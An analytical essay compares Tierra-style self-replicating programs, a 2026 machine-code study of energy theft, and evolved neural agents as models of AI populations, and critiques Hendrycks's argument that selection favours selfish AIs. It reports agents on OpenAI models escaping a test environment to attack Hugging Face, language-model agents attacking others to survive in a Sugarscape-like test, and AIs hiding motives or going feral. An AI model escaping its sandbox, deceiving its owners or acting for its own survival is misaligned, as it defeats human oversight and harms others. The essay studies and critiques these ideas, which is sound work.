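Tierra's programs share a memory of about 60,000 instructions, which come in 32 kinds. Each program has its own simulated processor, which tracks the next instruction to execute. The program also has its own block of memory, which other programs can read and execute but can't overwrite. To reproduce, a program requests a second block, copies itself there one instruction at a time, then splits off the copy, which gets its own processor.

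The system runs a few instructions from each program in turn. When the memory is about 80% full, the system starts removing programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom, and a program moves up when it makes an error, so the oldest and most error-prone programs tend to be removed first.

One bit flips for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so an 80-instruction program makes a faulty copy about once every 12 to 31 attempts. The system also flips random bits elsewhere in memory and occasionally makes a small error when executing an instruction.

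Ray wrote the first program himself. It had 80 instructions and did nothing except copy itself. Its descendants filled the memory after the system had executed about 400,000 instructions.

### How a program came to borrow another's copying code

Tierra's programs find places in memory by searching for short patterns. The ancestor marks its beginning with 1111, its copying code with 1100 and its end with 1110. It finds its length by searching for the beginning and end markers, and copies itself by searching for 1100 and executing the code that follows.

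A single mutation can change 1100, which marks the start of the program's copying code, to 1110, which marks the program's end. The program then calculates its length as 45 and copies only its first 45 instructions. The child has no copying code, but when it searches for 1100, it may find the pattern in a neighbour. Its processor then executes the neighbour's code to copy the child's 45 instructions.

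A parasite that uses its host's copying code doesn't directly harm the host, but it competes with the host for memory and processor time. When hosts become scarce, most parasites can't find copying code nearby, so they make errors and die. The hosts then recover, and the numbers of both rise and fall in cycles.

A parasite's advantage from being short depends on how the system divides processor time. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray reports that the ancestor needs 839 steps for its first copy and 813 for each later one, including about ten steps per instruction copied. A parasite with 35 fewer instructions should therefore save about 350 steps per copy. If every program gets the same number of steps per turn, the parasite can reproduce about 1.8 times as fast as the ancestor. If steps are proportional to length, the parasite gets 45 steps for every 80 the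 ancestor gets, and both need about ten turns per copy.

Ray saw small parasites proliferate when the rule for allocating processor time favoured short programs. When processor time was proportional to program length, programs of 80 to 90 instructions dominated for long periods, then quickly gave way to programs of about 400 to 800.

### From parasites to cooperators and cheaters

Ray's two papers describe the same sequence.

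| Length in instructions | How the program reproduces or defends itself |
|---|---|
| 80 | The ancestor copies itself |
| 45 | A parasite uses a host's copying code |
| 79 | A host resists the 45-instruction parasite |
| 51 | A new parasite can live alongside the resistant host |
| 80 | A hyper-parasite makes parasites copy it instead of themselves |
| 61 | Cooperators reproduce only when they have similar neighbours |
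| 27 | A cheater exploits the cooperators |

The 45-instruction parasite coexisted with the ancestor but soon died out when Ray placed it between two resistant hosts. He also tested 15 programs that were 51 instructions long, and only one could persist alongside those hosts. He doesn't explain how the resistance worked.

A hyper-parasite defends itself through its copying code. When a parasite executes that code, the code keeps control of the parasite's processor instead of returning it to the parasite, and replaces the parasite's record of its own location and length with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite's processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite.

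This drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of very similar programs. Cooperators then evolved. To begin a new copy, a cooperator jumps to a pattern at the end of the program before it in memory, and execution continues from there into the cooperator's own beginning. The jump fails if the neighbour isn't similar enough to have this pattern. A cheater can sit between two cooperators, catch the jump and substitute its own location and length.

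Ray links cooperation to the close relatedness of these programs. But relatedness is measured against the population average, so it isn't higher just because all the programs are similar. Ray also offers a more convincing explanation, which is that programs using a neighbour's pattern needed fewer instructions and so took less computation to copy. The neighbour loses nothing when another program uses its pattern, so this cooperation isn't altruistic.

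The arms race lasted about a billion executed instructions. Ray doesn't say how many runs reached its later stages, so it's unclear how often the full sequence occurs in Tierra.

Exploitation did not always reduce diversity. Ray started one simulation with hosts of 20 different lengths and no mutation, and only eight lengths remained after 30 million instructions. When he repeated the simulation with the 45-instruction parasite added, 16 lengths remained, including the parasite's.

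Evolution also made self-sufficient programs better at copying themselves. The shortest had 22 instructions and needed 146 steps per copy. Efficiency improved fastest without destabilising the population when about one program in four mutated per generation. The richest mixture of parasites and hosts appeared at lower rates, of one in eight or one in 16.

### Rewards for computing and replicators from random code

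*Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) builds on two later developments. In Avida, which Adami and Brown described in 1994, programs can earn extra processor time by performing logical operations chosen by the experimenter, so selection can favour abilities other than copying.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2024), in *Computational life*, started with random code and let programs interact. Self-replicating programs emerged without a handwritten ancestor.

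Jha and colleagues also began with random code but gave each program a limited supply of energy and a way to steal it from others. They wanted to know whether programs would evolve to steal if theft destroyed some of the energy.

### A steal instruction that wastes a fifth

The population has 16,384 programs of 32 bytes each, written in a modified version of the machine code for the Z80, a processor common in early home computers. In each round, every program receives 24 units of energy and is paired with another, chosen either at random from the whole population or from the four adjacent places on a grid. A program can carry unused energy into later rounds, up to a total of 255 units.

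The simulation joins the two programs into a 64-byte loop. Each program has its own processor and can read and change either half. Every instruction uses one unit of energy. The chance that a program executes the next instruction equals its share of the pair's energy, so a program with 30 units is three times as likely to execute it as a partner with 10.

There is no instruction for reproduction, so a program can reproduce only by writing its code over its partner's. At the end of the round, the simulation cuts the loop in half and returns both programs to the population. If one has fully overwritten the other, it now has two copies.

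The STEAL instruction takes δ units from the partner but gives the thief only 0.8δ. The rest disappears. Jha and colleagues express a program's change in energy after one meeting in terms of the energy it receives, ε, the number of instructions needed to copy itself, *L*, and the proportion of stolen energy that it keeps, α:

| Own behaviour | Partner doesn't steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
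| Doesn't steal | ε − *L* | ε − *L* − δ |
| Steals | ε − *L* + αδ | ε − *L* − (1 − α)δ |

The shortest handwritten replicator is 11 bytes long, and the formula treats copying it as 11 instructions. With ε = 24, *L* = 11, α = 0.8 and δ = 16, the results are:

| Own behaviour | Partner doesn't steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't steal | 13 | −3 |
| Steals | 25.8 | 9.8 |

A program gains 12.8 more units by stealing, whatever its partner does. But two thieves gain only 9.8 units each, while two programs that don't steal gain 13 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides end up worse off when each makes its own best move. Jha and colleagues found that theft stayed rare, whether they fixed the amount stolen or let the programs determine it, although theft should spread if programs met at random and reproduced according to these payoffs alone.

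### Why theft stayed rare

Jha and colleagues' main explanation is that theft drains the energy a program needs to finish copying. Suppose a thief steals once for each instruction it copies. Each of these steps costs the pair one unit for execution and wastes another (1 − α)δ. If both programs start with only ε units, they run out before the thief finishes when

2ε < *L*(1 + (1 − α)δ).

With thefts of 16 units, the 11 steps use 46.2 of the pair's 48 units of energy, so the thief barely finishes. With thefts of 32, each step uses 7.4 units, and the energy runs out during the seventh step. The loop then splits into two scrambled programs, neither a complete copy of the thief.

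This calculation overstates the danger to a thief whose partner doesn't steal, because it lets the partner's energy fall below zero, which the simulation doesn't allow. A partner with 24 units has only 24 to lose, so robbing it can waste at most 4.8 units, and the thief can still finish. The formula fits two thieves better, because they can steal the same energy back and forth and lose a fifth of it each time. Saved energy also postpones the shortage.

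Stealing also has a drawback under these rules. As Jha and colleagues describe the model, the new copy inherits whatever energy the overwritten partner had left. Suppose two programs each have 24 units and one overwrites the other using 11 instructions. The winner keeps 13 units and its copy has 24, for a total of 37. If the winner first steals 16 units, it ends with 24.8 and its copy has 8, for a total of 32.8, because the theft wastes energy that the copy would have inherited. Theft can still help if the extra speed improves the thief's chances of finishing first by enough to outweigh the wasted energy.

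### Tests without mutation and with different losses

Mutation might keep theft rare by breaking the STEAL instruction or damaging programs that copy slowly. Jha and colleagues tested this by turning mutation off. They added working replicators to 1% of a random population and, independently, the STEAL instruction to 1%. Thieves remained below 20% of the population, and significantly fewer persisted when each theft took 32 units than when it took 16, as the starvation formula predicts.

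So theft can stay rare without continuing mutation. But if the replicators and the programs with a STEAL instruction were chosen independently, only one or two of the 16,384 programs would have started as both. Most of the other programs with a STEAL instruction would probably have disappeared because they couldn't copy themselves. A stronger test would start with equal numbers of working replicators that do and don't steal.

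Another experiment varied the amount of energy stolen and the proportion lost, using randomly paired programs and a STEAL instruction that was easier to evolve. Thieves averaged 21% of the population when 75% of the stolen energy was lost and 20% when 5% was lost. If starvation were the main explanation, theft should have been much more common at 5%, because the formula predicts no starvation there, while at 75% it predicts starvation for every amount tested except the smallest.

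The share of thieves didn't rise or fall steadily with the amount stolen either. Thieves made up 31% of the population with thefts of 16 units, 8% with thefts of 24 and 30% with thefts of 64. Jha and colleagues conclude that wasted energy alone can't explain why theft stayed limited.

They suggest that the timing of reproduction also matters. To test this, they built a simpler model with 1,000 agents that each always cooperated or always defected. When two agents met, the one with more energy was more likely to replace the other. Suppose a cooperator and a defector each have 10 units of energy, and the cooperator loses 2 when they interact while the defector gains 3.5. The defector has a 63% chance of replacing the cooperator if the model compares their energy after the interaction, but a 50% chance if it compares their energy before.

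Defectors took over under the first rule and cooperators under the second, even though mutual defection wasted the same amount of energy under both. When the timing could also evolve, cooperators won unless mutual defection created energy, and even then they kept a substantial share of the population.

This shows that timing can reverse the result, but it doesn't establish that timing explains the machine-code experiments. In those experiments, stealing makes a program immediately more likely to act next, which resembles the rule that favoured defectors.

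### Uneven energy and joint tasks

Jha and colleagues also gave some places more energy than others. Programs paired only with their neighbours ended with much more energy and more structured code than those paired at random. Efficient replicators appeared first in the rich areas and later spread into poorer ones.

Local meetings therefore helped when energy was uneven. But the reported comparison covers only energy and structure, so it doesn't show that random pairing led to more theft. The measure of structure can also be misleading, because it rises when a population contains many copies of the same program, even a simple one.

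In further experiments, programs could earn energy by doing arithmetic. Each program in a pair could do a solo task, adding a fixed number to its own input, or a joint task, adding its partner's input to its own. If both did the solo task, they earned 120 units each, and if both did the joint task, they earned 144 each. If they chose different tasks, the one doing the solo task earned 168 and the other 48. The programs mostly evolved to do the joint task, especially when they met neighbours. But when they had to find their own way to share inputs, joint answers became much less common.

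Energy inheritance may help explain this result too, because a program that overwrites its partner keeps both rewards in its own lineage. Two joint answers bring the pair 288 units, compared with 240 for two solo answers and 216 for one of each.

### Cooperators that overwrite their partners

Jha and colleagues call programs "cooperative" if they don't steal energy, but acknowledge that these programs aren't harmless, since they still reproduce by overwriting others. The payoff table counts the energy a program loses to theft but not the loss of its code.

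In one recorded meeting, for example, a thief with 157 units of energy stole 16 from a "cooperator" with 200. The cooperator then overwrote the thief's first STEAL instruction. The thief stole once more, which left it with more energy than the cooperator, but when it returned to the start of its code, the altered instruction sent it to a command to stop. The cooperator had stolen nothing, but it won by replacing the thief's entire program with a copy of itself.

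Programs could also exploit their partners without a STEAL instruction. In another version, Jha and colleagues removed STEAL and deducted resources for each instruction from the half of the memory it used, whichever program executed it. Some programs evolved to do their copying from the partner's half, using the partner's resources. This strategy resembles that of Tierra's parasites, which used their hosts' code to reproduce, although Jha and colleagues call it mutualistic.

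Theft became common under different energy rules. In one experiment, neighbours could steal or share energy, the program with more energy always acted first, and programs with more than 128 units received no free energy. With transfers fixed at 16 units, stealing spread through much of the population when each program lost energy for the instructions it executed. When programs instead lost energy for the half of the memory used, sharing became dominant.

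Self-replicating code therefore doesn't lead only to parasitism. The energy rules matter here, as they did for cannibalism in Polyworld and for parental feeding, because they determine which programs supply the energy for reproduction, how much energy exploitation wastes, and which programs keep the rest.

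## Which is the closer model of AI populations: evolved neural agents or self-replicating programs?

Evolved neural agents, such as those in Polyworld, are the closer model of how today's AI systems behave, because both kinds of system act through numerical weights that nobody wrote by hand. Self-replicating programs, such as those in Tierra, are the closer model of how AI systems are copied, because software can be copied exactly and easily. Neither is a good model of how a population of AI systems changes over time, because people still decide which systems to train, copy and withdraw, much as dog breeders choose which dogs to breed.

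The choice of model matters because some researchers use evolution to predict what AI systems will become. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition will produce AI systems that are selfish towards people. Whether the simulations support this argument depends partly on which of them resemble AI development.

### What each population inherits and who copies it

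The last column describes language models, which are networks trained to predict text, and the agents that companies build from them.

| | Evolved neural agents | Self-replicating programs | Today's AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is inherited | Weights, or genes for wiring or rewards | The program's own code | Designs, training data and methods, and sometimes weights or written instructions |
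| What produces behaviour | Weights responding to sensors | Instructions executed in order | Weights responding to text and other input |
| Who does the copying | The simulation | The program, sometimes with a neighbour's code | Developers and customers |
| Source of variation | Random mutation, sometimes crossover | Copying errors and random changes in memory | Engineers' changes, new training and new instructions |
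| What is selected for | Survival and offspring, or a score | Getting copied | Test results, usefulness, price, safety and sales |
| Whether individuals learn | In some worlds | No, though some can rewrite code | Mostly before release, and afterwards from text they are given |
| Size | From 33 to about 78,000 weights | Tens to hundreds of instructions | Billions of weights or more |

A language model with ten billion weights would be more than 100,000 times as large as the largest evolved networks of Bejjani and colleagues. A language model can also have a concept of attack before it meets another agent, while a small evolved network has only what selection has put into its weights.

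An AI "population" can mean a company's successive models, the running copies of one model, or agents that share a model but follow different prompts (written instructions). Copies of one model have identical weights, so selection among them can act only on differences in their prompts or stored notes.

### The case for neural agents

A population's behaviour depends on how its members respond to what they sense, including one another. The best argument for neural agents as a model is that their responses, like a language model's, come from many weights acting together.

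People therefore have to judge both kinds of network by their behaviour. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry describes his dispute with three biologists and AI researchers who had published a warning about "evolvable AI". They argue that anyone evaluating a complex AI system will have to rely on its visible behaviour. Boudry thinks this is probably true, but points out that people bred dogs successfully for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

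Self-replicating programs are much easier to explain than language models, whose behaviour nobody can explain by pointing to one altered weight. In Tierra, for example, Ray could trace the first parasite to one altered marker.

The comparison is weaker for the origin of the weights. Most evolving worlds rely on random mutation, while developers train language models by calculating how to adjust each weight. Neural MMO trains its agents in a similar way, but they have no descendants. Agents that inherit a reward and then learn their behaviour combine inheritance with training, but they start life knowing nothing. A language model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing before it is put to use.

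### The case for self-replicating programs

Hendrycks gives the main argument for treating AI systems as software that reproduces. He writes that an AI could make perfect copies of itself without limit, while humans need nine months to produce a child and about 20 years to raise it. The child shares only half of a parent's genome. A copied AI system is fully developed from the start and has everything the original had.

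Selection can then reward copying itself, as in Tierra, where parasites could spread because copying them took less computation. An AI system that rented its own servers might face similar pressure, because money it spent on useful work could not go toward running more copies. Jha and colleagues built their machine-code world around this kind of shared budget for work and copying, and they link it to AI systems that can modify how they make decisions.

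Exact copying produces no variation. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as a marginal case of Darwinian evolution because they reproduce without mutating. Ray had to build copying errors into Tierra to make anything evolve. If AI systems copied themselves perfectly, their numbers could grow very fast while their behaviour stayed the same, unless they or their owners also changed the copies.

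A language model's weights also contain no copying routine like the one in Tierra's ancestor, so a person or an agent with access to the files has to start the copying. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay called their use of many short-lived sandboxes a replication strategy. But starting more agents on other machines isn't the same as copying a model's weights, and the reader gave no evidence that the agents copied any weights.

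### AI development as breeding

Boudry and his fellow philosopher Simon Friederich think both models miss the most important fact about AI systems: humans control their reproduction. GPT-4, for example, didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Biologists commonly consider an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and Boudry and Friederich argue that by this standard AI systems have so far been thoroughly domesticated.

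They don't claim that a bred system is safe, since selection favours whatever the breeder wants. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, but they have also made some vicious, and an army could breed vicious AI too.

Breeding AI systems also differs from breeding animals. Companies borrow ideas from their rivals, so a new model can inherit from many others at once. Engineers can redesign a system from scratch instead of waiting for small improvements to add up. They have some idea of what a change will do before they make it, while a mutation in Polyworld is as likely to go in one direction as in the other.

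Simulations with a fitness function are therefore more relevant to AI than they might seem, because they are experiments in breeding. When Yaeger bred Polyworld agents for complex networks, for example, he got agents that spun in circles, because complexity was a poor measure of what he wanted.

AI developers can make the same mistake. Hendrycks points out that people who try to reward an AI for telling the truth actually reward it for saying what they already believe. If they are wrong, selection favours an AI that agrees with them. Boudry and Friederich accept that breeders who don't understand what they are breeding can get nasty surprises, such as poisonous potato varieties, but they argue that an unexpected trait needn't be a selfish one.

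### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks has two main premises: natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. The argument is easier to assess in four steps:

1. AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection.
2. Selection among them will be strong enough to override what their designers want.
3. Selection tends to favour selfishness.
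4. The things that make selfish creatures cooperate won't make AIs cooperate with humans.

He concludes that the most influential AIs will be selfish and that humans will gradually lose control of them.

The conditions in the first step come from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems clearly meet all three, as Boudry and Friederich agree. Spaniels also meet them, though human breeders do the selecting. Since a population can meet the conditions no matter who or what does the selecting, we can infer little from them about what will evolve.

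#### Whether competition overrides the breeder

Most of the disagreement is about the second step. Hendrycks expects selection to be strong if there are many different AIs, fierce competition, and generations that could last minutes instead of decades. He answers the objection that humans do the selecting by arguing that a company that refuses to use the most effective AI may lose to one that uses it, so its choice isn't really free. If people choose whatever keeps them competitive, he argues, we might as well call it natural selection.

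Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "selection" partway through his argument. He uses a broad definition, which includes breeding, to show that selection will occur, but then predicts selfishness from the record of wild animals, which evolved without a breeder. Boudry and Friederich add that competition can favour safety. Airlines, for example, compete for passengers who don't want to crash, and flying has become much safer.

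The airline example helps Boudry and Friederich's case only if customers notice the danger and care about it. Passengers share the risk of a crash, but a company whose AI deceives someone else may profit from it. Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge that AI has far more uses than aircraft do, and that its developers understand how it works far less well.

Neither side offers a calculation. Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) criticized Hendrycks's paper for this, noting that evolutionary biology and economics have many models he could have used. Even a very simple model helps show where the two sides disagree.

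Hendrycks imagines one company telling its AI not to break the law, while another tells its AI not to get caught. Suppose the second AI earns more, so that in each generation customers make 10% more copies of it than of its law-abiding rival. Suppose also that regulators or customers catch and withdraw a share *q* of its copies in each generation. Relative to its rival, its numbers are then multiplied each generation by

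1.1 × (1 − *q*).

The lawbreaking AI becomes more common relative to its rival if *q* is below 1/11, or about 9%. Over 50 generations, the ratio of lawbreaking AIs to rivals grows about ninefold if *q* is 5%, and falls to about 1/29 of its starting value if *q* is 15%. Hendrycks in effect assumes that *q* will be low compared with the commercial advantage, while Boudry and Friederich assume that it will be high.

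Faster generations can change the result. Suppose a lawbreaking AI keeps a 10% advantage in every generation, and regulators catch 15% of its copies each month. It loses if there is one generation a month but wins if there are ten, because regulators then catch only about 1.6% of the copies per generation. Speed therefore favours Hendrycks's side of the argument only if the AIs reproduce faster than people can inspect them.

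#### What selfishness means here

In the third step, Hendrycks uses "selfish" to describe an AI whose behaviour spreads its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends anything. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of an AI that reduces human control by helping people build AIs that are more intelligent but harder to understand. By this definition, an AI that automates a job and leaves someone unemployed is often selfish too.

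This makes the third step easier to defend and the conclusion less alarming. A spreadsheet program that replaced bookkeepers might count as selfish, but it wouldn't resist being switched off. To argue that selfish AIs would also deceive their owners or seek power, Hendrycks needs to show that these traits help an AI spread. He gives plausible reasons why they might. For instance, an AI that is hard to remove from a company's daily operations is more likely to survive. But whether such traits help depends on the same race between advantage and detection.

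Hendrycks's fourth step concerns reciprocity and kinship. He observes that people rarely cooperate with ravens because ravens have little to offer in return, and he expects humans to have little to offer much more capable AIs. Kin selection won't help either, since AIs are more closely related to one another than to us. He writes that kin selection works only when the cost–benefit ratio exceeds relatedness, which is Hamilton's rule backwards. The error doesn't affect his conclusion, because the rule never favours a costly act when relatedness is zero.

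His prediction that AIs will favour one another needs qualifying. Relatedness is measured relative to the population, so selection wouldn't favour helping among AIs that were all copies of one model. If two models competed, though, selection could favour AIs that helped copies of their own model against the other.

#### AIs that hide their motives

An AI that understands how people select it could pretend to be obedient. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would need selfish motives before it had any reason to hide them, so pretense can't explain how selfishness first evolves. They also say that each generation would have to become slightly more selfish without its designers noticing and selecting against the change.

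This is a good reply to the claim that natural selection will create selfish AIs. It is less reassuring about AI in general, because selfish motives could have another source, such as training on human writing. Boudry and Friederich say they don't rule this out.

They also agree with Hendrycks that if AIs "go feral", copying themselves and competing for computers and money without human supervision, selection could produce dangerous drives for dominance and self-preservation. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents for this reason. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he still argues that this isn't about to happen.

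### Which steps the simulations support

The simulations strongly support the first step. In the worlds of Hamon et al. and Bejjani et al., nobody ranked the agents, but their behaviour still changed because some left more descendants than others.

These simulations can't test the second step, because their designers decide in advance whether a score, an energy budget or both will determine which agents reproduce. No agent in them can bargain with the experimenter, hide from a regulator or make itself too useful to remove. The closest example of agents outwitting a designer is the spinning in Polyworld, which raised a score that the agents didn't understand.

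The evidence on the third step is mixed. Agents evolved to kill one another without any reward for killing, and unrelated robots evolved to emit no light while feeding. But theft stayed rare in most of the machine-code experiments of 2026, and parents evolved to feed their young. Hendrycks counts helping relatives as a form of selfishness, so both the killing and the feeding fit his theory, and the simulations can hardly prove it wrong. Whether agents harm others seems to depend on whether they benefit from it. When Bejjani and colleagues made attacks weaker, agents attacked less often.

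The sharing robots give the fourth step some support, because they mostly kept their food when their groupmates were unrelated. However, those robots had no way to reward generosity or punish greed. Humans currently pay for the electricity, own the computers and choose which models to keep, so an AI has much more to gain from pleasing them than a robot had from sharing with an unrelated groupmate. Hendrycks's argument is about what happens when AIs stop depending on humans, and none of these simulated worlds includes a dependent population that becomes independent.

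### Language-model agents that can share, attack and reproduce

Researchers have also put language models into simulated worlds like those of the neural agents. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) used a world of 30 by 30 cells based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of agents competing for a resource. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1 and reproduction used 150, while food supplied 50. Agents died when they ran out of energy. They could also exchange messages with their neighbours.

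Every agent in a given simulation ran on the same model, whose weights never changed, and a child inherited nothing that could make it behave differently from its parent. So the experiment can show what the models had already learned in training, but not what selection produces.

Masumori and Ikegami first let agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduce but not share or attack. The population grew exponentially over 200 steps, which they take as a sign of an intrinsic drive to reproduce. But the prompt asked each agent to choose one of six actions, including reproduction, so an agent that chose at random would reproduce one time in six when it had enough energy. A better test would compare the models with random agents that had the same amount of energy.

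When the researchers allowed sharing and attacking and capped the population at 60, the models behaved differently from one another. GPT-4o shared often and attacked occasionally. Gemini 2.5 Flash also attacked, while GPT-4.1-mini often tried to reproduce and shared very little.

The harshest test put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. The researchers then repeated it with one sentence added to the prompt, telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

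| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked, told it was a game | Shared, told it was a game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

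All these figures are multiples of one sixth, so each probably comes from only six trials. GPT-4o would then have attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The paper also says that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in this test, and neither did their makers' smaller models.

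Masumori and Ikegami call the attacks evidence of genuine survival instincts, but leave open whether the models were just matching patterns. The prompt makes pattern matching quite likely. Agents read in it that they would die without energy and that they could kill others to get it. A model trained on thousands of stories about desperate people can continue one without having a survival instinct. If the extra sentence did change GPT-4o's behaviour, that would fit this explanation, because a model that is continuing a story would respond differently to a different opening.

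In another test, agents were told to fetch treasure from the north. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When the route crossed poison that the prompt described as deadly, four models, including GPT-4o, complied only a third of the time, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time. The agents that refused may have been protecting themselves, or they may have concluded that they couldn't collect the treasure if they died.

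Whether an agent's tendency to attack evolved or came from training matters a great deal for predicting how its behaviour will change. An evolved tendency should weaken over many generations if attacking no longer gives agents an advantage, while one that came from training will stay the same until somebody changes the model or the prompt. The distinction may not matter much to anyone deploying such agents, since the attacked agent loses its energy either way.

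### Advice passed from one generation to the next

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, added inheritance in the form of text. Twelve agents running on the same model each wrote a one-sentence strategy, then played a donation game for 12 rounds. The six that ended with the most resources survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the game began again. The experiment ran for ten generations.

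Each agent started with 10 units. In every round, half the agents were donors and half were recipients, and a recipient received twice what its donor gave. If nobody gives, everyone finishes with 10. If donors always give everything, each recipient has 10 + 2 × 10 = 30 units after the first round. Recipients then become donors, and the amount doubles every round, reaching 61,440 after the twelfth. Half the agents then hold that much and the other half hold nothing, so the average is 30,720.

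An agent could still do better by accepting gifts and giving little, because no two agents met twice. To discourage this, donors could see how much the recipient had given in the previous round, and how its partner had behaved before that.

Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each of three models. Donations among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents grew substantially in three runs, where the first generation had given 50% to 54% of its resources on average. They did not grow in the other two, where the first generation had given 44% and 47%. GPT-4o agents became slightly less cooperative in all five runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents sometimes improved for several generations before cooperation collapsed.

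The researchers then let donors punish recipients by giving up some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up poorer. Claude agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters and ended up richer on average than they had without punishment. If the 0.06% figure covers all five runs, they punished about four times in 7,200 encounters, so the threat may have mattered more than its use. With so few runs, the improvement could also be luck.

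Vallinder and Hughes's setup is closer in several ways to real AI populations than either Polyworld or Tierra. The agents got their weights from training and differed because of their prompts, and they were kept or dropped based on an outside score. Vallinder and Hughes compare the end of a generation to users switching away from an agent that does badly. But real users would choose among different models, and each of these populations used only one.

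Inheritance through text also makes variation far from random. Mutations in a neural agent's weights are random, but a language model reads its predecessors' advice and revises it. In the best Claude run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while in the best GPT-4o run they were often less generous. Selection favoured the more generous agents in only six generations of the Claude run, so much of the rise in cooperation may have come from how Claude rewrites advice.

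Yaeger compared natural selection with random breeding, and a similar test could show whether selection among the agents produced the cooperation. Researchers could choose the six survivors at random instead of by their resources, and let the new agents read their strategies as before. If donations still rose as quickly, the cooperation would be a product of Claude's training, and selection would have contributed little.
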